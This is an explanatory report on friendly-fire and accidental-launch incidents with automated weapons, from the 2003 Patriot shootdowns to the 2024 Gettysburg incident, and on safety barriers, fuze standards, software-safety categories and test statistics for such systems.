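Both the battery and the Tornado had IFF problems. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but it had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission, and it concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Some failures of this kind gave the crew no warning. The inquiry was confident that a Mode 4 reply would have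 prevented the engagement. The missing Mode 1 codes may not have mattered, because a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would have prevented Mode 1 replies too.

It is uncertain whether a person made the final decision to fire. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, and Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says they acted on their computer's recommendation, which fits semi-automatic mode. But Hawley traces both accidents to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. If the crew did approve the shot, their approval added little, since everything they knew about the track came from the system that had misclassified it.

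American and British investigators emphasized different causes. US Central Command said that Patriot misidentified the Tornado because the aircraft's transponder had failed. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry named eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: its criteria, rules of engagement, doctrine and training, isolated operation, and IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's IFF, the routing of aircraft, and the instructions to aircrew.

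The longer list is more useful for preventing another accident. McCarthy argues that investigators who look for one failed component tend to miss unsafe interactions between parts that work as intended. For example, the published route and the Patriot criteria each served a sensible purpose, but the planners had not considered the batteries' positions when they wrote the approach procedures.

### The F-16 and the launchers on standby

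On 24 March an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery because he believed its radar had targeted his aircraft. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The pilot, too, had attacked his own side because he relied on a signal that was consistent with an enemy weapon.

The National Interest's *Fact*, citing an account by the analyst Lambeth, reports that when Patriot radars locked onto other aircraft, some pilots released chaff, manoeuvred hard and called airborne controllers to get the lock broken. The usual figures for Patriot's errors exclude these events because no missile was fired.

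After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, they seem to have wanted a second look before any shot. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but standby acted as an interlock, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This safeguard was weak because the effect of returning a launcher to ready depended on the computer's mode.

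| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | System waits for an order to fire |
| Automatic | No launch | System fires at a track that meets its criteria |

An officer who thinks the battery is in semi-automatic mode can order "ready" as a precaution, but the battery will fire on that order if it is in automatic mode and a track already meets the criteria for firing.

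### The F/A-18, 2 April

Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s that passed near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, an entry that users can edit, puts the loss of White's jet at 00:45 local time on 3 April, which was still 2 April in Universal Time. There is no published minute-by-minute timetable, but the order of events is fairly clear.

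A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and judged that it and the troops it was defending were the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The tactical director, the officer who controlled engagements at the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

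The battery's computer was in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and two interceptors launched at once. White radioed that he could see the launches. He tried to evade the missiles, but they hit his aircraft less than ten seconds later. His wingman returned safely.

Central Command wrote that the batteries had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile, but did not explain why. Hawley writes instead that electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track. The interceptor, a new type called PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found the F/A-18 and homed in on it. If Hawley is right, the interceptor hit a jet that had played no part in triggering the launch, the same danger already noted with mines that release homing torpedoes.

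His account also shows why the second battery's report deserved less weight than it got. If a battery reports a missile 99% of the time when one is present and 1% of the time when none is, its report multiplies the odds of a real missile by 99. But if the interference that fooled the first battery would also fool the second 90% of the time, the second report multiplies the odds by only 1.1. The crews had no easy way to know whether the two reports were independent, and agreement between two radars of the same type felt like confirmation.

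The published accounts also disagree about the order. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News quotes the summary itself, in which the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", in violation of proper procedures. This wording fits Hawley's account, in which the director meant only to prepare and either did not know or forgot that the battery was in automatic mode. But according to the same summary, the staff had to launch a missile quickly, so they probably expected to fire within moments anyway. The director's mistake removed the last chance to reconsider, though it is impossible to know whether anyone would have done so.

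An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the director because, in its view, he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and the timing supports him. Less than ten seconds passed between the launches and the hit, in which the director would have had to realise that missiles were in the air, that he had caused the launch and that the target was false. Central Command decided not to discipline anyone.

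### Two in eleven, or two in 41,000

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance in the war and judged its defence against missiles a substantial success. Batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the panel counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

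It also identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire accidents. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly. Patriot, the airborne radars and the Navy's Aegis ships did not share and match their tracks in the way planners tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating methods, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack better than the war that took place. The operating protocol was "largely automatic" and crews had learned to trust the software, but friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

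Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, of which two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board instead compares these two accidents with about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot batteries, which makes them look rarer.

| Denominator | Number | Wrongful shootdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by American units | 11 | 18% |
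| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Every flight paired with every battery | 2.46 million | 1 in 1.23 million |

The last row is an upper limit on the number of times a Patriot battery could have made a mistake, because no aircraft flew past all 60 batteries and many flights may not have come near any.

The 18% figure indicates how far an observer could trust a Patriot launch as a sign of a real enemy missile. Like the figure for the imaginary ship's gun, it depends heavily on how often the enemy attacks. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at defended areas instead of nine, and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the figure would have been about 2%.

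The figure based on flights is closer to the risk a pilot faced, but it can make the system look safer than it was. The 41,000 flights include all those that Patriot had no opportunity to attack, as well as those that escaped only because a pilot took evasive action or an operator intervened.

Neither figure is precise, because there were only two accidents. A standard 95% confidence interval for two in 11 runs from about 2% to 52%. The large denominator matters because rare errors become likely when a system has enough opportunities to make them. If each of the 2.46 million pairings had carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of a wrongful shootdown, the chance of at least one during the war would have been about 91%.

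### From operators to monitors

Hawley's explanation starts with how automation changes the operator's job. An operator who controls each engagement stays busy and keeps up with the situation. When the computer takes over the routine work, the operator becomes a monitor with little to do for long periods, but must still notice a rare error and correct it at once. Hawley concludes from research on human performance that people are bad at this kind of monitoring.

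Part of the difficulty is vigilance, or staying alert when almost nothing happens. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for a study of the accidents, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Up to 40 American batteries were deployed for about 30 days and made 11 engagements in total, one for every 109 days of a battery's service, so most crews never fired. An operator who has lost track of the situation also takes longer to notice a problem and intervene, and a crew just woken from sleep would be slower still.

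The crews also trusted the system too much. Operators learn to stop checking a system that is usually right, but a run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A system that was wrong in a quarter of its engagements would still get nine in a row right about 7.5% of the time (0.75⁹). Few crews in 2003 had seen a real engagement, so their trust came mainly from training and from the Army's belief in the system.

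Overtrust explains the two accidents better than poor vigilance does. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the track, queried it and acted within about a minute. Near Karbala, two batteries and a command centre all responded within seconds. The operators in both cases were paying attention, but their information was wrong and their training gave them little reason to question it.

Hawley argues that people who monitor an automated system need more expertise than ordinary operators, because they have to understand how the computer reaches its conclusions to recognise a bad one. After 1991 the Army instead reduced both the experience of its crews and their training. The training concentrated on certifying people for duty, and the Army's own board later criticised it for rewarding "rote drills" over critical thinking. Routine postings also moved operators on before they became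 proficient. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever mode it is set to.

His account should be read with some caution, because he had warned the Army about these dangers and the accidents vindicated him. But he set out the argument in a 1992 paper, long before the shootdowns, and a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. The British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system.

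*Patriot Wars* is weaker on the size of these effects, because it gives no experimental figures for how much attention fades or how often operators accept a wrong classification. Hawley says that specialists can predict the kinds of error that will occur much better than their number or timing. His evidence therefore gives good reason to expect accidents like these, but it cannot show how many a better-trained crew would have prevented. Bode and Watts likewise regard thorough training as necessary but "not a panacea".

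Hawley would keep automation because he thinks an attack by many ballistic missiles at once would overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling each shot. He also thinks crews can trust a machine too little as well as too much, and he wants them to use difficult cases to learn when to trust the system and when to check it.

### Would better classification and IFF have been enough?

An engineer might reply that the human problems were secondary. If Patriot had recognised the aircraft correctly, nobody would have needed to correct it.

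This is largely true of the Tornado. A working Mode 4 transponder would have prevented the engagement, and criteria limited to Iraq's missiles might have prevented it too. Either change would have been more reliable than depending on an isolated crew to overrule its display within a minute.

The reply works less well for the F/A-18. If interference created the track, a perfect transponder on White's aircraft would not have helped, because the computer was following a missile that did not exist, and a real ballistic missile would not have answered an IFF query either. Better filtering might have removed the false track. But the tactical director did not know that his order would fire the missiles, and neither better filtering nor better IFF would have corrected that mistake. A clear display of the mode, or a rule that only an explicit order to fire could release a launcher, would have addressed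 it.

The reply also depends on the repairs arriving. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said that joint tests had revealed communication problems in telling friend from foe as early as the start of the 1990s (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). The Defense Science Board had seen Mode 4 perform poorly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. A commander in 2003 had to work with the existing IFF, and could reasonably have compensated for it with slower firing rules or with safe corridors for returning aircraft, which the panel recommended.

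Better technology would still have helped pilots a great deal. If it had cut the error rate by 90%, the expected number of wrongful shootdowns in a war like this one would have fallen from two to 0.2, and the chance of at least one to about 18%. Commanders would have had to keep planning for the error even then.

The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control, but Hawley argues that people are poor at supervising automatic systems, and a ballistic missile leaves them little time to try. More control would help most where operators have time and outside information, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have had with a proper link to headquarters.

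### What changed afterwards

Immediately after the second accident, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that would have tested the restriction. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

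In Britain, the senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that the cockpit warning would appear in all failure modes. Both measures are meant to alert a crew when their transponder fails, so that they can use the procedures for flying without IFF. Those procedures existed in 2003 but were useless to a crew who did not know that their IFF had failed.

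The US Army added checks to the process of approving an engagement, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted Patriot could be wrong. But the Army had not substantially lengthened its training, crews still moved on too soon, and operational tests of new software still produced similar incidents, especially when events departed from the script. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, had meanwhile pointed out that a realistic test of a battalion needed simulated friendly aircraft as well as enemy missiles, since a test with only enemy missiles cannot show how often the system would fire at friendly aircraft.

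In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that Patriot still has both an automatic and a semi-automatic mode, but that the Army no longer uses automatic mode because of past friendly-fire incidents. In either mode the computer classifies tracks and sends IFF queries by itself, but in semi-automatic mode an operator decides whether to fire.

That statement is stronger than Hawley's account would suggest, since he wrote that ballistic-missile engagements need more automation than semi-automatic mode provides. The Congressional Research Service draws its description of the system from the defence publisher Janes and the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. It does not explain how crews now handle such engagements, a question that matters for Patriot's use in the Gulf in 2026. The statement covers only the US Army. The paper lists 19 foreign governments that have acquired or sought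 to buy Patriot, but does not report which mode their crews use.

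## Safety engineering for weapons that can fire without an operator

In 2003, Patriot batteries fired because tracks met their criteria for an enemy missile. Other weapons have fired when nothing met their criteria, because of a broken part or a maintenance mistake. Engineers guard against such accidents with barriers that work even if the targeting computer is wrong.

### Two missiles and a gun

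On 6 September 1982 Commander Henning Olsen, the Danish navy's leading expert on the Harpoon anti-ship missile, was testing the missile system on the frigate *Peder Skram* after replacing several parts when one of the missiles launched. It passed several merchant ships, including a full car ferry, and exploded 34 kilometres away among holiday cottages at Lumsaas. The explosion destroyed four cottages and damaged nearly 130 others, but hurt nobody. According to Balsved's *Missile Incident at Lumsaas (1982)*, the manuals stated that no missile could launch unless someone turned a special key in the control panel, but the key was in the captain's safe.

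The day after the accident, the naval judge advocate told Olsen that a technical failure had caused it, but a week after the launch, the admiral who headed the Naval Material Command blamed human error. A commission court then held Olsen solely responsible, partly because he had not responded to warnings on the control panel. Olsen admitted that he might have ignored some blinking lights. Balsved writes that a second commission found Olsen guilty again, but also that it reduced the charges against him to almost nothing, and these accounts are hard to reconcile.

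The dispute reached the Danish parliament, as recorded in Folketingstidende's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om fjernelse af ukontrollable missiler* (1984). The defence minister conceded that safety "in the broadest sense" had not been good enough, but declined to take sides in the court case. An opposition member, Pelle Voigt, said the minister had recently reported a defective fuse and circuit board in the ship's system. Voigt doubted any of the investigators would confirm this. He believed the safety system itself had failed. He also believed, though he offered no evidence in the debate, that the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had pressed Denmark to blame Olsen to protect a sale to Greece.

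Olsen may well have ignored a warning, but the design still seems mostly to blame. If the key had worked as the manuals claimed, his mistake could not have launched anything. In July 1981 the American destroyer *Coontz* had accidentally launched a Harpoon during a similar test, and McDonnell Douglas had told the US Navy that this could happen if people did not follow the manuals precisely. The Danish navy had not heard about it. McDonnell Douglas later settled Denmark's claim for the sum the government had paid the cottages' owners.

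In October 2007 an American Patriot unit in Qatar accidentally launched a missile during a training exercise. The missile destroyed itself over farmland and hurt nobody. DefenceTalk's *Pentagon confirms accidental Patriot launch* (2007) quotes a senior American general who said within days of the accident that he did not know why or how the missile had launched. An electrical fault, a mistaken order or a simulated target that met the firing criteria in automatic mode could each cause such a launch, so this accident is only a possible example of a fault that bypassed the criteria.

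The same month, eight South African anti-aircraft guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, for an exercise at the army's training centre at Lohatla. The gun on the far right jammed. Technicians repaired it and the crew resumed firing, but the gun swung left and fired along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. Defence minister Lekota told parliament that one barrel had fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007).

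Other accounts of the burst differ. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) puts it at an eighth of a second. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), published the day after the accident, reported that the gun fired hundreds of shells and emptied its magazines while an officer tried to stop it. The minister's figure is more plausible because it came after several days of inquiry, and a burst that short would have ended before anyone could reach the gun.

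Journalists also suspected the software at first, as in The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007). The army's board of inquiry and the police rejected that explanation, along with negligence. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that they found a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and the minister said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it. Army Technology reports that inspectors found broken spring pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type.

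Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disputed the board's finding that there was no negligence. His information suggested that nobody had fitted the gun's end-stops, which are mechanical limits on how far it can turn. Their absence would explain why nothing stopped the gun when a broken pin caused it to swing. If Young was right, the board was too quick to rule out negligence.

The crew at Lohatla had set the gun to manual and were firing at ground targets, and Olsen was not attacking anything. Stricter criteria for recognising an enemy would have made no difference in either case.

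### Barriers between a fault and a shot

Requiring separate permissions to arm a weapon and to fire it protects against a single slip, such as an operator leaning on the fire button of an unarmed gun. But people can give both permissions because of the same mistake, as they did on *Saratoga*. Automatic mode removes much of the protection, because activating the weapon in effect gives permission to fire in advance. Near Karbala in 2003, the tactical director gave the only missing permission by ordering the launchers to "ready".

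A physical interlock, such as a key switch, can keep the firing circuit open until someone closes it. While the circuit is open, a programming error cannot fire the weapon because the computer's command cannot cross the switch. But the switch cannot stop current that reaches the rocket motor by another route, such as through a damaged cable or circuit board. Such a fault could explain how a Harpoon launched while its key was in a safe, as could a key switch that sent a signal to the electronics instead of breaking the circuit. On the evening of the accident, Danish crews disconnected the firing cables of their Harpoons, according to Folketingstidende. This is a stronger barrier than a key, but the missile cannot be fired until someone reconnects the cable.

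The guns at Lohatla had computerised no-fire sectors, but these worked only in electric mode. In manual mode the crew aimed the gun and clamped the barrel, and apparently nothing else held it when the gearbox connection broke. Mechanical end-stops work in either mode. The neighbouring guns stood at about 90 degrees to the line of fire, so stops set well short of that angle would have protected their crews. The exercise probably needed an arc of only ten degrees, which is about 260 metres wide at 1,500 metres, the distance of the nearest targets. A no-fire sector cannot protect a friendly aircraft that flies through the arc where the gun is free to shoot.

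Time and area limits reduce the danger from a weapon that people have forgotten or that has strayed. Suppose the invented ship's gun leaves automatic mode after an hour unless an operator renews it. If the crew forget about the gun after an exercise, it handles about 12 harmless tracks in that hour, and the chance of a wrongful firing is about 0.025%, compared with 16.5% if it stays in automatic mode for a month. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm an autonomous system can do before a person corrects it. A time limit caps that harm even if nobody is watching, but it does not prevent a false match in the first hour. An arming delay in a mine only postpones the danger. An area limit relies on accurate position data, so false navigation signals can defeat it.

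Self-checks can find faults early. If the gun's computer tests the IFF transmitter every minute, it can alert the crew to a failure before every friendly aircraft starts to look unknown. The check will not reveal a failed transponder on an approaching jet, because it tests only the gun's own equipment. Testing can also be dangerous. *Peder Skram*, *Coontz* and the cruiser *Lake Erie* all fired during tests of their weapons, so a crew should disconnect the firing circuit or remove the ammunition before testing.

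The remaining barrier is an automatic return to a safe state, in which a weapon makes itself harmless if it detects a fault or loses contact. The Patriot missile in Qatar did this by destroying itself. *MIL-STD-1316E*, the previous edition of the American fuze standard, requires an electrical fuze to drain its firing energy within 30 minutes of a failure. It also requires sea mines to disable themselves after specified events and time, so the sterilisers described earlier are a design requirement.

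Some processes cannot be reversed once they start. In April 2024, during a compulsory test on the Danish frigate *Niels Juel*, the crew activated the booster rocket of a Harpoon missile and could not deactivate it. Maritime Danmark's *Skibstrafikken i Storebælt frigivet på ny* reports that the missile might have flown up to 7 kilometres, although its warhead was unarmed. The authorities could only keep people away, and closed part of the Great Belt strait for hours, according to The Maritime Executive's *Busy Shipping Lane off Denmark Closed Due to Malfunctioning Harpoon Missile* (2024).

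The safe state can also be unclear. A ship's gun that switches itself off after a fault does not endanger passing aircraft, but it leaves the crew undefended, so designers have to decide in advance which danger matters more.

### Fuzes that wait for the physics of launch

A fuze sets off the explosive in a shell, bomb or missile. It must do nothing during years of storage and rough handling, then work within seconds of launch. According to *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a set of slides from the American defence industry association NDIA, most fuzes up to the First World War relied on a single safety mechanism, and warheads were prone to going off by accident. In the Second World War, designers began to require two independent physical conditions before a fuze could arm.

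The modern American standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires a fuze to have at least two independent safety features, each of which prevents it from arming by accident. A different physical condition must release each feature, and designers should avoid relying on conditions that the munition might meet before launch. At least one feature must depend on something that happens after launch begins.

Firing an artillery shell, for example, pushes it forward with great force, and grooves in the barrel make it spin. If the shell is dropped on concrete, the impact may briefly resemble the push of firing, but the shell does not spin. A shell that rolls down a slope spins without getting the push, so neither accident releases both safety features.

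The fuze also has to sense these conditions itself. NDIA's *Fuze Safety Design Quiz* describes a missile whose guidance computer signals to the fuze that it has measured ten times the acceleration of gravity for eight seconds. The quiz treats this signal as an invalid way to release the first safety feature, apparently because a faulty computer could send it while the missile was still in its rack.

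A sensor reading can cause the ship's gun to fire, and a dead IFF receiver makes it more likely to fire at a friend. A fuze keeps the shell from exploding unless it gets a reading, so a dead acceleration sensor turns the shell into a dud. Suppose a fuze has two safety features, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing by accident and a 1 in 100 chance of sticking when the shell is fired (both figures are invented). If the failures are independent, the shell arms by accident once in 100 million cases, but about 2% of fired shells do not explode and can injure people who find them later.

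MIL-STD-1316 cannot prevent an explosion after an accidental launch, because the weapon undergoes the same physical forces as in an intended one. *Peder Skram*'s Harpoon accelerated and flew like any other, so its fuze could arm. A fuze also cannot prevent heat from setting off the explosive directly. On an American aircraft carrier in January 1969, exhaust from an engine starter heated a pod of rockets until one warhead exploded, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 28 people, according to slides from NDIA. Part of the remedy was to develop munitions less sensitive to heat and impact.

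Revision F of the standard dates from 2017. According to SAI Global's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023), the current edition is a February 2023 notice that revalidated Revision F.

### Grading software by how much it controls

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, covers hazards in all kinds of military equipment and ranks remedies by effectiveness. The most effective is a design that removes the hazard, followed by changes that make an accident less likely or less severe, safety devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone when an accident could kill or seriously injure people. By this ranking, the Harpoon's blinking lights and the instruction to follow its manual precisely were weak protection, and end-stops at Lohatla would have been much stronger.

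Engineers usually grade a hazard by its severity and probability. The Department of Defense considers this inadequate for software, because the probability that a software function will fail is hard to estimate and "cannot be based on historical data". Most programs are written for one application, so engineers can't calculate a failure rate from many identical copies in similar use. The department's safety standard therefore considers severity together with how much control the software has, including whether anyone has time to intervene.

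Software falls into five categories of control. In category 1, the software controls dangerous hardware and nobody can reliably detect an error and step in. In category 2, an independent safeguard has time to detect the error and step in. In category 3, something outside the software, such as a person, must complete the command, and there are several independent protections. Category 4 software only provides information that influences decisions, and category 5 software has no effect on safety.

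The hypothetical gun's category depends on its mode and its operator. The last column gives the standard's criticality index for an error that could kill someone. An index of 1 requires the most checking.

| Mode | Operator | Category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Absent or asleep | 1 | 1 |
| Automatic | Alert, but five seconds is too short to intervene | 1 | 1 |
| Automatic | Alert, with enough time and independent information | 2 | 1 |
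| Semi-automatic | Alert, with several independent protections | 3 | 2 |

The standard's name for category 2, "semi-autonomous", is confusing here because the gun in that row is in automatic mode. An operator who sees only the gun's own display is hardly an independent safeguard, so it would be prudent to put that gun in category 1 even if the operator is awake.

An index of 1 requires developers to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and to test it in depth for safety. They must do all of this whether the operator is alert or absent, so they cannot skip work by promising that someone will watch the gun. The index measures only how much checking the software needs, so it stays at 1 when the operator falls asleep, even though a wrongful firing then becomes much more likely. A commander deciding whether the crew can safely sleep has to estimate that risk separately.

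Requiring a person to approve each shot can lower the index to 2, at which point the standard's minimum requirements no longer include analyzing the code. That would be too lenient if the crew had little information apart from Patriot's own classification, as was the case for the crew that shot down the Tornado. The standard partly guards against this because category 3 requires independent sources of information and protection as well as a person's approval.

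The version in force appears to be MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, which GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists as the most current. In the Pentagon presentation *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) describe the change as covering the prevention of civilian harm, so the 2012 software categories probably remain. They also report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that revision F was still only a proposal. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May, still cites MIL-STD-882E.

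### What a clean test record proves

The American directive on autonomous weapons requires testing, but even a perfect test record supports only a modest claim. Suppose engineers present the gun with n harmless tracks and it matches none of them. If the true rate of false matches is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

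(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the rate of wrongful firing is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials do not prove it. A gun with a rate of 1 in 1,000 that tracked 300 harmless objects a day would fire wrongly about twice a week if nobody intervened.

| Rate the engineers want to support | Clean trials needed | Time at 300 tracks a day |
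|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 500 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 27 years |

The last row matters because MIL-STD-882E generally treats an accident as "improbable" only if its probability is below one in a million. Failures in testing make that threshold harder to demonstrate, since one false match in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound to about 1 in 630.

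This arithmetic makes the accidents of 1982 and 2007 less surprising. Olsen had tested Harpoon systems hundreds of times, but 300 tests without a failure would have supported an upper bound of only 1 in 100 on the failure rate. Two days before the deaths at Lohatla, another battery's eight guns each fired between 500 and 800 rounds successfully. Those 4,000 to 6,400 rounds would support a bound of roughly 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 2,100 per round. Even this overstates the evidence, because the rounds were not independent trials. Each shot can weaken a pin, so thousands of safe rounds may make it more likely to break on the next one.

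If engineers test a gun's software by replaying one recorded flight 3,000 times, and the program always gives the same answer to the same input, they have done one trial. To run 3,000 trials, they need 3,000 different flights, chosen to represent the traffic that the gun will meet. Scharre argues that as systems become more complex, the possible interactions within them and with their surroundings become too numerous to verify.

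A change of surroundings can make the bound meaningless. Suppose the 3,000 clean trials took place over the open ocean, and the ship then moves to a coast where one track in ten is a kind of aircraft that never appeared in the trials. If the gun falsely matches one in 20 of those aircraft, its overall false-match rate is at least 1 in 200, five times the supposed upper limit. More trials over the ocean would lower the calculated bound without revealing the problem. In war, an enemy can also look for the readings that fool the gun and produce them on purpose.

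Engineers can reduce the problem by testing deliberately difficult cases and reporting results separately for each environment. A crew arriving in new waters can also keep the gun in semi-automatic mode and count how often it recommends firing at something harmless. If it makes no such mistake on the first 3,000 harmless tracks, which would take ten days, the crew have evidence that its error rate there is below about 1 in 1,000. That would still be weak support for switching to automatic mode and leaving the gun unsupervised.

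## Automatic defences and autonomous drones in combat, 2022–2026

A crew that keeps a weapon in semi-automatic mode relies on a person to catch errors that testing missed. The captain of the American cruiser *Gettysburg* had that job early on 22 December 2024, and he decided to fire at friendly jets. Some newer drones choose their targets after leaving their operators' control, so they have no person to catch these errors.

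### The order to fire on *Gettysburg*

*Gettysburg* ran air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The group had just launched its first strikes on the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement that was attacking shipping. The Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than *Gettysburg*'s crew expected.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes what followed, based on a 152-page Navy investigation released in December 2025. Between 23:25 and 23:26 Universal Time on 21 December, *Gettysburg* fired two surface-to-air missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. One missile destroyed a jet whose two crew members had just ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The ship's crew had mistaken the aircraft for Houthi anti-ship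 missiles.

The equipment that should have identified the jets had been failing for weeks. CAPSS (2026), an Indian centre for air-power studies, reports that the ship deployed with known faults in its IFF, in the Link 16 network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, and in a network that combines radar data from several units. Link 16 went down for about three hours that evening. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the IFF sometimes displayed old replies or none at all, and sometimes failed to match replies with the shared tracks. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing the missiles.

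The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty, so a missing reply looked like strong evidence of a missile. They also thought that all friendly aircraft had landed, and they had labelled the two jets "unknown". Suppose that one unknown track in ten is a missile, and that missiles never reply. If the IFF misses only one friendly reply in 100, a missing reply raises the chance of a missile from 10% to 92%. If it misses half of them, the chance rises to only 18%. A captain who did not know about a fault that severe would be confident that the track was a missile when it probably was not.

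In his Station HYPO essay *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes an interlock that might have saved the jet. Before any missile launch, the ship automatically sends an encrypted IFF query, and the system blocks the launch if the target aircraft replies. Eyer writes that these replies sometimes stuck in the ship's computer because of a software fault that nobody had disclosed to the crew. He wrote the essay in February 2025, before the investigation came out, and relied on unnamed sources. Navy officers later confirmed part of his account, telling reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

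Eyer also reports that ships under attack had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". This is a weapons control status, a standing order that sets how sure a unit must be of a target's identity before it fires. Under that order, a friendly jet whose reply was lost was a legitimate target.

### What the human decision added

Despite the faulty equipment, the investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had far less information.

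Evidence that the jet was friendly did not reach the captain in a form that made him stop. According to Eyer, one operator on *Gettysburg* had earlier received a valid IFF reply from the jet. The ship then lost the track when it reduced its radar coverage, and someone labelled it a missile when it reappeared. Another operator recognised the jet's radar emissions but reported them by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier announced over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

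Senior officers on the carrier could also have cancelled the engagement. At 23:25 the group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was monitoring the battle for the admiral, gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes. Most of that time came after both missiles had launched, so a prompt order might have prevented only the second shot, which the investigators thought the admiral should have stopped.

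It is unclear whether anyone on *Gettysburg* tried to save the second jet. AP (2025) reports that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact, while the jet's crew said they saw the missile's motor burn out before it passed behind them. Both accounts could be true, since a missile keeps flying after it loses guidance.

The group's training had not prepared it to catch such a mistake. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and one officer complained that their joint exercise had lasted just two days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames insufficient shared training, poor group cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge a doubtful decision strongly enough. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s,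 other mishaps* adds that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, as Patriot crews had in 2003.

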